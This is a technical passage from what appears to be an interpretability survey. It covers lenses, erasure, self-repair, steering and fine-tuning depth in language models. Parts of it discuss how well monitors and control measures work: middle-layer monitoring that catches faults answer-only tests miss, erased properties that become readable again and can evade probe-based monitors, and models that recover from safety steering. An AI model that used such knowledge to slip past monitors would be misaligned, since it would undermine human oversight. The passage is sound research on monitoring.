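A probe needs labels for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels and no training. It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state. For layer 20 of a 32-layer model:

```
model's logits = W · norm( h(20) + updates from layers 21 to 32 )
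logit lens     = W · norm( h(20) )
```

Here W is the output matrix and norm is the rescaling step before it. The lens gives the prediction the model would make if layers 21 to 32 added nothing.

However, the output matrix is suited to final-layer states, and earlier states can have a different average and use different directions for the same content. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the resulting bias. They averaged the logit lens's probability for each token over many texts and compared these averages with the model's own average output probabilities, which an unbiased lens would match. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits. In some other models, the lens's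 top token was often the input token for more than half the layers.

Their correction, the tuned lens, adds a trained matrix and a trained vector for each layer:

```
tuned lens at layer k = W · norm( A_k · h(k) + b_k )
```

The vector b_k approximates what the skipped layers add on average, and A_k maps the directions used at layer k to those used at the final layer. Training minimises the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final output. This objective doesn't depend on the correct answer, so it doesn't reward the lens for extracting facts that are absent from the model's output.

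The tuned lens had much less bias and predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth tested. When Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that most affected the lens, the model's own output also tended to change a lot. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and on chat text it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

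Neither lens proves that the model uses an intermediate prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the logit lens as correlational for this reason. Testing whether the model uses it requires removing or patching part of the model's computation.

### Correct answers that later layers overwrite

Researchers have used both methods to find cases where a network's middle layers give a better answer than its output. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. In one version, every example was mislabelled in a consistent way, so all the sports items might be labelled "animal". The researchers then used the logit lens to read the answer at each layer.

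In GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, true and false examples led to similar accuracy until about layer 13. Beyond that, accuracy kept improving with true examples and fell with false ones. Switching off parts of the network after layer 16 showed which components were responsible:

| GPT-J, average over 14 datasets | False examples | True examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All layers after 16 off | 47.7% | 64.0% |
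| Only their attention off | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Only their feedforward blocks off | 38.0% | 65.8% |

The late attention blocks caused nearly all the damage. Each attention block consists of parallel units called heads, and some of the late heads copied labels from similar earlier examples. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the gap between true and false prompts by 38.9% on average.

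The experiment shows that GPT-J's imitation of the swapped scheme happens in the late layers. This imitation is not necessarily an error, because continuing the scheme is a reasonable response when every example follows it. Stopping early helped much less in some other models, by about 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX. In the newer Llama 2 7B, though, stopping at layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets.

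In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, 96 models in all. They trained each one to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, the first digit of Bob's sums was one too high. They then trained probes only on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's.

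In the middle layers, the probes mostly kept tracking the truth even when the model's output was false. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the probes were trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. In later layers, the probes sometimes matched the model's false output.

The truth was still recoverable from the final layer. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels on final-layer states from Bob's prompts, it scored 0.862, nearly the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. But a probe trained only on Alice's prompts may learn either the truth or the model's answer, because the two coincide there. Late in the network, the coming answer has a strong signal of its own, and a probe that has learned it will fail when the model gives a false answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore choose the earliest layer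 at which the probe's advantage over guessing is at least 95% of its maximum.

Most of the models learned the quirk through small LoRA additions. When Mallen and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the best method's recovery on hard questions fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model. This modest drop suggests that probe results from lightly fine-tuned models may be somewhat too high.

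### Wrong answers that later layers correct

The reverse pattern appears in newer models. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, tested 17 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main test used 278 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ only in an element such as a negation, which reverses the correct choice between the same two answer tokens. At each layer k, Deng computed

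```
margin(k)     = lens logit of answer 1 − lens logit of answer 2
preference(k) = margin(k) on prompt A − margin(k) on prompt B
```

The second subtraction cancels any general tendency to favour one of the words. If preference(k) has the opposite sign from the final layer's, the state at layer k favours the answer that the model doesn't give. Deng uses "wrong-dip" for the largest such reversal between 25% and 90% of the way through the network. The models got at least 97% of the pairs right, so the answer they didn't give was nearly always the wrong one.

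The logit lens alone would have given a false picture here. For Llama, it put the dip at 0.72. When Deng patched the middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and measured which answer they produced, the dip was only 0.023. Comparing each chat model with its base model by patching gave these changes:

| Model | Change in the dip after chat training | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | No |
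| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | No |

Chat training made the middle layers worse in the larger Qwen2.5 models and slightly better in Llama. The effect depends on how the developer trained the model and isn't a general property of aligned models.

To check that late layers do the correcting, Deng switched off the updates from the last 15% of layers in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Accuracy on the negation pairs fell from 98% to 95%, and the failures were concentrated among pairs with large dips, as the theory predicts. In the third of pairs with the largest dips, 11% of answers changed, compared with none in the third with the smallest. On a second set of pairs, about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. Most answers with a large dip did not change, which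 suggests that the correction is usually complete before the last 15% of layers.

Correct outputs did not guarantee correct middle layers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers brought a Qwen2.5-1.5B model to 100% accuracy on new examples but raised its patched dip from 0.129 to 0.360. When Deng added a penalty on wrong preferences at 30% to 85% of depth, the model reached the same accuracy with a dip of 0.043. Testing only the answers would not distinguish the two models, but monitoring the middle layers would. Most of these results come from a single training run and a choice between two tokens, so it is uncertain how far they extend to open-ended answers.

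### Concepts that fade before the output

Some content appears in the later layers and is gone by the last one. In 2025, Lindsey asked Anthropic's Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, and measured how closely the hidden states aligned with a direction for that word. "Thinking" here means only this alignment. In more recent Claude models, the alignment rose and then fell back to baseline by the final layer.

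A 2026 replication covered 14 open-weight models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. Asking for the word raised its alignment in every model, usually in the second half of the layers. The return to baseline was clearest in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, the two largest Qwen models tested. The instruction hardly affected how well the Qwen models copied the sentence. In the Tulu 3 models, which are based on Llama 3.1, the word was still detectable at the final layer.

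Lindsey suggested that the word might fade because a capable model becomes confident about the next token. The replication only weakly supports this. Confidence, measured with the logit lens, usually rose before the word faded, but a later rise didn't reliably go with later fading. Whatever the cause, neither the output nor a probe at the final layer would reveal a concept that was clearly present a few layers earlier.

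### Whether late layers only polish the wording

If late layers did nothing but choose words, a constraint in the middle would be fairly safe, because the substance of an answer would already be fixed. An early version of this idea comes from Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, who studied GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They proposed four stages, with blurred boundaries:

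| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine tokens into words and names | Deleting the first layer ruins the output |
| Feature engineering | Build up meaning from context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn meaning into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that add noise | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

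Deleting a layer or swapping two adjacent layers preserved 72% to 95% of the models' prediction accuracy, except when the change involved the first layer or, in Pythia, the last. Such tests understate what a layer normally contributes if other layers compensate for its absence.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran sharper tests by skipping one layer at a time, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems, and measuring what changed. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected what the layers after it computed and had almost no effect on later tokens. For the current token, though, late layers mattered about as much as early ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token and doesn't compute intermediate results for later use.

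That supports the polishing view only in part. The choice of one token can be the whole behaviour, as when a model starts an answer with "Yes" or "No". Csordás and colleagues also ran the model on fixed text. When a model generates its own text, late layers affect which tokens it produces, and those tokens influence later ones. Their experiment describes layers after ordinary training, not what the same layers could learn if fine-tuning rewarded a behaviour that a penalty kept out of the earlier layers. In the two-weight network discussed earlier, the second layer added nothing before fine-tuning and reversed the output afterwards.

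Newer results also make it harder to say where refinement begins. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the tests to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and to versions trained for long reasoning. In the 32-billion-parameter chat model, on a test of everyday reasoning, layers switched from cancelling parts of the hidden state to strengthening them 69% of the way through the network. The logit lens's prediction came halfway to the final output, measured by KL divergence, at 95%. Some of the delay may come from the lens's bias, and Hu and colleagues describe their lens measures as somewhat unstable. Neither reasoning training nor harder problems moved the transition much deeper.

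A small overall change in the hidden states can alter the answer. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) compared neighbouring layers of Llama 2 7B Chat and found large shifts between layers 8 and 14, with little change after layer 15. Removing the strongest few components of the hidden states in the region of large shifts changed how the model reasoned through multiple-choice questions, while the same edit at layer 20 did not change the final answers. Yet in the base version of this model, Halawi and colleagues found that the layers after 19 lowered accuracy on every dataset with false examples. An average over whole hidden states can miss a change in the few directions that decide between two labels.

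Late layers also make some information harder to use. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the hidden states of every layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by an average of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The pattern held for transformers and for Mamba, a different architecture. Specialising in predicting the next token apparently makes the states somewhat less useful for other tasks.

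The last few layers can also change how certain an answer looks. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) used the logit lens to examine confident answers, right and wrong, from base and chat models. Both kinds of model settled on their final token only after at least 85% of their layers. In chat models, the top token's lead then grew sharply over the last two to four layers, until its probability reached 95% or more, whether or not it was correct. The high final probability is expected because the study selected confident answers. The more informative findings are that the increase came so late and that it was much smaller in base models.

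These depths can be consistent with Deng's because the two studies measured different things. Deng compared two candidate answers with each other and found that the preference in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models last disagreed with the output at 55% to 59% of depth. *The Alignment Paradox* required the final token to outrank every other token in the vocabulary. A model can favour "safe" over "unsafe" by the middle of the network and still rank an unrelated token first until near the end.

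## What later layers do after an edit to a fixed network

Late layers can overwrite or correct the leading answer at the middle layers, even in an ordinary run. A researcher can test how much they can correct by editing the hidden states at one layer. If the edit turns H into H*, the model outputs g(H*), where g is the function that the later layers compute. The edit doesn't change the weights, so g stays the same, downstream drift is zero, and any recovery comes from computation that the model already had. Fine-tuning could always leave the later weights as they are, so the same layers could recover at least as much after training as they do in the fixed network.

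### Erasing a property at one layer

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) uses linear probes to remove a property from hidden states. The researcher trains a probe to predict the property, sets the hidden states' components along the probe's directions to zero, and trains a new probe on what remains. This repeats until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied INLP to BERT, a 12-layer Google model that learns by filling in missing words. They erased a property from the hidden states and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. Any projection destroys some information, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows erasure after the last layer, with the word itself visible to the model:

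| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy, no edit | Random directions removed | Property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

Erasing information about grammatical relations from BERT's hidden states meant removing nearly all of their 768 dimensions. Erasing information about where phrases start did not harm BERT's performance, although that information could be read accurately with a probe.

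Elazar and colleagues then erased a property at one layer and trained new probes on every layer after it. When BERT could see the word, the probes could soon detect its part of speech again after an erasure at any of the first seven layers, scoring only 5.7 to 12.7 points below their usual accuracy. Erasures at higher layers lowered their accuracy by 16.6 to 46.4 points. Recovery after an early erasure may be easy because the hidden state still identifies the word, which usually determines its part of speech.

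When the word was masked, the pattern reversed. After an erasure at layer 2, probe accuracy on all later layers was 32.7% to 42.1%, not far above the 31.8% from always guessing the most common label. The other properties showed no consistent trend with the word masked. So networks don't always undo early erasures, and the outcome seems to depend on whether the later layers have another source for the same information.

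### LEACE and concept scrubbing

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that amnesic probing assumes an eraser that removes the property and nothing else. INLP is far from such an eraser. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces INLP's cycle of probes with one formula. It rests on a theorem about linear probes trained with any convex loss, such as the loss in logistic regression. These probes can do no better than a constant prediction if, and only if, the hidden states have the same average for every label. A linear probe's average loss on a class is never lower than its loss at the class's average hidden state, so if those averages are all the same, no linear probe can beat one that makes the same prediction for every hidden state.

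The formula that makes the averages equal is

```
erased h = h − W⁺ · P · W · (h − average h)
```

The matrix W rescales the hidden states so that all directions vary equally and independently. P picks out the directions that vary together with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This edit changes the hidden states less than any other edit that consists of a matrix and a constant. Removing a yes-or-no property takes out at most one direction. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the tags partly readable.

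The choice of erasure method also changed which layer looked important. With INLP, erasing parts of speech did the most damage at layer 6. With LEACE, it had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues also found the peak at layer 11 after subtracting the effect of random projections, so the peak at layer 6 probably reflects damage to other information. The effect may be largest at layer 11 because only one layer follows it, which leaves little chance to rebuild what is missing, or because BERT uses parts of speech most at that point. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the full procedure with LEACE and with a simpler method, mean projection. Both removed the target property more fully than INLP and distorted the rest of the hidden state less.

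*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal averages do not stop a linear score from ranking one group above another, a gap in the guarantee that matters for monitors. Suppose one group scores 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, while everyone in the other group scores 0. Both averages are 0, but an alarm set at 0.5 catches 90% of the first group and none of the second. A single unit in a later layer can apply the same threshold and make the property linearly readable again, as two units could in the earlier four-point example.

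*LEACE* also introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer, removing it again whenever it becomes linearly readable. The researcher has to fit the erasers in order because an edit at layer 5, for example, changes the states at layer 6, and an eraser fitted to the original layer 6 states may miss the directions that now hold the property. The researcher therefore fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, runs the next layer on the edited states, and repeats this process at each later layer.

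*LEACE* reports how well scrubbed models predict text, in bits per byte, where lower is better:

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech scrubbed with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Guessing from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The random erasures removed as many directions and had almost no effect, so these models clearly depend on linearly readable grammar. But scrubbed Pythia 12B did worse than guessing from token frequencies, which requires no grammar, so the loss of part-of-speech information alone can't easily explain the damage. The fixed later layers were probably also receiving inputs unlike any they received in training. An older erasure method, SAL, did more damage and raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24.

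### Self-repair after a component is removed

While erasure targets information, other experiments remove a component that promotes the model's answer and test whether later components compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this to a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They ablated (removed) an attention block by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt, and averaged over 15 such replacements.

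They measured the block's importance for the model's top token in two ways. The direct effect is what the block's output adds to the token's logit through the output matrix, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the block is removed and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose what the block computed.

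McGrath and colleagues recomputed the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. In one example, removing the attention block at layer 18 made the attention block at layer 20 contribute more. Several later feedforward blocks had been lowering the top token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

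The compensation tracked the loss most closely at layer 23, where the size of the loss explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. That figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the logit was restored. By that depth, nearly all of the response came from feedforward blocks. Ablations very late in the network produced little response because few layers remained to compensate. Researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate this way from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

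Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, narrowed the ablation to single attention heads and widened the text to a general training corpus. They defined

```
self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect
```

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The researchers found self-repair in several families of models, mostly for heads in later layers, but it was unreliable. Removing the same head could lead to no repair on one token and so much on another that the correct token's logit rose. For some heads with large direct effects, the fall in the logit had no clear relation to the direct effect.

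Part of the repair comes from normalisation and needs no response from later layers. Before the output matrix, the model divides the final hidden state by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. If a logit is 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of it, removing the head leaves 14.5. A 2% rise in scale brings that to 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, which they treat as a rough indication. The normalisation in Llama models has the same effect.

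A few neurons account for much of the remaining compensation. Suppose a later neuron responds to an attention head by cancelling 70% of what the head adds to a logit. The logit then gains a net 0.3 for every 1 the head contributes. Removing the head also removes the cancelling, so the logit loses only 0.3. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most in the last feedforward block made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where that head mattered most. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt.

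It is unsettled why trained models respond this way, since they are never ablated in normal use. Rushing and Nanda discuss an "iterative inference" hypothesis, in which each layer's input is a draft of the answer and the layer reduces the remaining error. If an early head fails to do its job, the signal that the job is needed remains, and a later head can act on it. In a task where a model has to copy a name, they gave backup heads in later layers the input of the heads that normally do the copying, and the backup heads began copying names. However, some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired when ablated, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

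This means that a component's contribution overstates how much removing it will suppress a behaviour. However, the experiments measured only the logits of single tokens, so they don't establish that a whole suppressed behaviour would return.

### Corrections between neighbouring layers

Later layers also compensate for earlier ones when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates that layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer's update tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. For unrelated random vectors with 4,096 entries, the similarity would almost never be as low as −0.1. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and absent in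 GPT-2 and Phi.

The opposition depends on the earlier layer's output. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's update, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the update, the next layer sometimes added content in the removed update's direction, much as in self-repair.

They also estimated how the next layer responds to a small push d along particular directions. For some directions, the layer adds a multiple λ of the push:

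```
push after the next layer = d + λ · d = (1 + λ) · d
```

Among the fifty directions that contributed most to the earlier layer's update, λ clustered around −1 and around 0.5. A push along a direction with λ near −1 nearly vanishes after one layer, while a push along one with λ near 0.5 grows by about half. The calculation treats the layer as linear, so it holds only for small pushes.

This correction could explain why steering often needs large strengths. Earlier work had amplified features to as much as ten times their highest natural value, and the correction began to weaken once a layer's output had more than doubled. Patrawala and colleagues suggest steering along directions that the next layer leaves alone, but they didn't test either idea on a steered model.

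### The best layer for steering

Researchers compute a steering vector from the hidden states at one layer and can add it at that layer or another. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing a behaviour such as refusal and the other its opposite. They ran the model on each question with each answer, took the difference between the hidden states at the answer letter, and averaged the differences over many questions. They then added or subtracted this average at every token after the prompt.

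To find the best layer, they tried each in turn and measured the effect on 50 new questions per behaviour. The effect peaked at nearly the same layer for all seven behaviours. At layer 13 of the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting correction by humans) raised the average probability of a corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Sycophancy hardly changed on the same test.

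Newer models peak at similar depths. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) swept the layers of two Llama 3 models with the same kind of vector:

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 13 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40 | 14 or 15 | 35–38% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32 | 15 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80 | 29 | 36% |

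The 70-billion-parameter model reached the same peak effect as the smaller one but needed stronger steering, and its text degraded less at high strengths. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) tested refusal vectors at every layer of three Llama 2 models and found that steering became less effective as the models grew. The two results are compatible if larger models mainly need stronger steering.

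### Why the peak comes before the middle

One explanation of the peak is that later layers transform or overwrite an early edit. The other is that a late edit leaves too few layers to turn an abstract direction into words. Both could be true, since they concern opposite sides of the peak.

Panickssery and colleagues took the vectors from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and added them at other layers. At some earlier layers, the vectors worked even better than at layer 13. The layers in between had evidently not erased them, so early layers must do badly in the ordinary sweep partly because the vectors computed there are poor. This fits with a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states, in which refusing and complying answers separated abruptly at layer 10. Before that layer, a difference between averages has little of the behaviour to capture.

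When Panickssery and colleagues added the same vectors at later layers, the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Fifteen layers remained after that, so a shortage of layers is a weak explanation. They suggest that the model has by then already used the information for further processing. If layer 16 has used the refusal direction to start computing an apology, changing that direction at layer 18 comes too late. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is also evidence against the idea that steering needs a fixed number of later layers. Its best layer for steering has 51 layers after it, more than the 8-billion-parameter model has in total.

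An edit at a late layer can still change the output. At the final layer, adding a large enough multiple of a token's row of the output matrix will push the model to pick that token. A late edit fails when it adds a direction that stands for a general behaviour, because the model needs further computation to turn that direction into particular words.

Panickssery and colleagues used one multiplier for all layers in their sweeps, a flaw that affects both explanations. Hidden states grow much longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length makes up a smaller share of the state when it is added at a later layer. This growth is gradual, so it is unlikely to cause a steep drop at layer 17, but it could shift the peak by several layers. Testing the same vector at a range of strengths at every layer would give a fairer comparison.

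### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A steered model sometimes recovers while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them at every token towards unrelated topics. Llama-3.3-70B began one answer with standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

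Such restarts occurred in 7.4% of that model's steered answers, and the second attempt was better in 3.8% of all answers. For each of the four smaller models, the second figure was below 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. The count includes only answers with an explicit statement that the model is starting again, so it misses any recovery without one.

Off-topic text is enough to prompt a restart, without any special sensitivity to the edit. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings of steered answers to the same model with steering switched off. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and succeeded in about 95% of those. Active steering made restarts rarer and less likely to succeed. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time.

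This route also involves the layers before the steering point. Each token the model produces becomes part of its input, and these layers process it normally, so an edit at a later layer can't prevent them from detecting that the text has gone wrong.

With steering on, the model's continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no on-topic text before them and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length. Text the model wrote after its own restarts scored 54.5, so recent on-topic words account for roughly half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, which may be especially helpful as context, or from computation inside the model that counters the steering. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Setting 26 SAE latents associated with self-correction to zero cut the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random latents did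 not reduce it.

McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80, although their vectors came from an SAE trained at layer 50, because the earlier layer gave clearer cases of recovery. They suggest that an earlier edit leaves more layers to process and possibly correct it. In Gemma-2-27B they also tried two layers and kept the earlier one, where recovery was more common. Both observations fit this hypothesis but support it only weakly, because they chose the layers where recovery showed up and did not run a full sweep.

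Recovery could weaken both attacks that alter hidden states and steering that a developer uses for safety. Adding an instruction to stop when going off-topic raised the rate of restarts in Llama-3.3-70B from 7.4% to 31.7%, so a prompt can change how well a steering edit keeps its effect.

### Where a fact is located and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding where a model holds a fact helps in choosing which layer to edit. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original states in a few adjacent layers and measures how far the answer recovers. For a prompt about which city the Space Needle is in, noise cut the probability of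 "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

ROME edits a fact by making a small change to one feedforward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Unlike steering, this changes weights, but only at one layer, so every later layer still computes the same function as before. ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J because tracing points to early and middle layers on average. For individual facts, tracing often pointed to other layers, such as 16 to 20.

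Across 652 facts, the strength of the tracing result at layer 6 had a slight negative correlation (−0.13) with the success of an edit there. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Much of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from the failure at layer 28, the last layer tested, because edits at every other tested layer achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement. Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the task, including one built to resemble tracing as closely as possible. In that variant, tracing results had some relation to editing success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

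An edit can succeed away from a fact's apparent location because it only has to write something that the later layers will turn into the new answer, and can leave the old fact in place. ROME stores the new fact so that the model retrieves it at the subject's tokens, and an attention block in a later layer must then move it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The edit at layer 28 probably fails because that is the last layer, so no attention block follows its feedforward block to move the fact.

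## Where fine-tuning changes a network, and what anchoring one layer prevents

Fine-tuning can change a network's computation, whereas a fixed network can respond to an edit only with computation it already has. How much a constraint on one layer prevents during fine-tuning therefore depends partly on which layers would change without it. If training would mostly alter the last few layers, a constraint on a middle layer would prevent little, because that part of the network would hardly have changed anyway.

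### Change by depth in ordinary fine-tuning

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured how much fine-tuning changes a network at different depths, using 240 training runs on 15 language models with about 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but they included Mamba and a recurrent network. Billa passed the same 290 inputs through each model before and after fine-tuning, averaged the hidden states over the tokens, and compared them at seven depths, from 10% to 100% of the way through the network. A line fitted to the change against depth has a positive slope when the change grows towards the output.

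The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs and about −0.03 in the other. Two of the five training methods used in these runs favour a positive slope by design, because one uses lower learning rates for earlier layers and the other freezes the bottom half of the network. But the slope was also positive with LoRA and when every layer had the same learning rate. Twelve further runs on larger OPT and Pythia models gave positive slopes too.

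Architectures differed in how much of the change occurred in the last layer. By CKA, one of Billa's two measures, the last layer accounted for 37% of the change in RoBERTa-base, 47% in Pythia-160M, 69% in Mamba and all of it in OPT-125M. The OPT figure depends heavily on the measure. By Procrustes distance, the other measure, the last of the seven depths accounted for only 56% of the change when OPT continued ordinary language-model training.

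A positive slope can also occur when the change peaks before the output. Billa trained Pythia-160M with SimCSE, a contrastive objective that pulls together two representations of the same sentence and pushes representations of different sentences apart. The Procrustes distance was 0.13 at 10% of depth, about 1.2 from 40% to 75%, and 0.57 at the last layer. The fitted slope was still +0.42 because the earliest layers changed so little.

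These figures don't identify which layers changed their own computation, because the hidden state after a layer also includes the changes made by all earlier layers. Suppose fine-tuning changes the update from each of 12 layers by the same small amount, in unrelated directions. The total change after the last layer is then √12, or about 3.5, times the change after the first, even though every layer changed equally.

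A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the later layers. Billa trained only the top layers of BERT-base and Mamba-130M, froze everything below them, and increased the number of trained layers until the final loss came within 5% of full fine-tuning. Training two of Mamba's 24 layers was enough for ordinary language modelling, and one of BERT's 12 for judging whether one sentence follows another. Filling in masked words required training six layers in BERT, and SimCSE required training the whole network in both models. So the later layers can learn some tasks from unchanged hidden states but not others. The tasks that needed only one or two layers are weak evidence, though, because Mamba had already learned language modelling in pretraining and BERT came with a trained output layer for the sentence task.

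### Equalising the size of each layer's step

Late layers might change most simply because they receive larger gradients. To test this, Billa rescaled the weight change in every layer after each training step so that

```
size of weight change / size of weights = 0.001
```

and kept its direction. Billa applied this control to five smaller models. In three of them, each layer's feedforward block works on the hidden state after attention has updated it (sequential blocks). In the other two, both components read the same state (parallel blocks). The table gives the Procrustes slopes for each model's original pretraining objective and for SimCSE:

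| Model | Blocks | Pretraining objective: ordinary | Equal steps | SimCSE: ordinary | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |

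With equal steps, the slope remained under the pretraining objective in every model except Pythia. Under SimCSE, a contrastive objective, it remained only in BERT. Under Barlow Twins, another contrastive objective, it remained in all three sequential models but disappeared in both parallel ones.

The difference between block types did not hold at a larger scale. On language modelling with equal steps, the slope was 0.099 for OPT-1.3B and 0.265 for Pythia-1.4B, so the parallel model now had the steeper slope.

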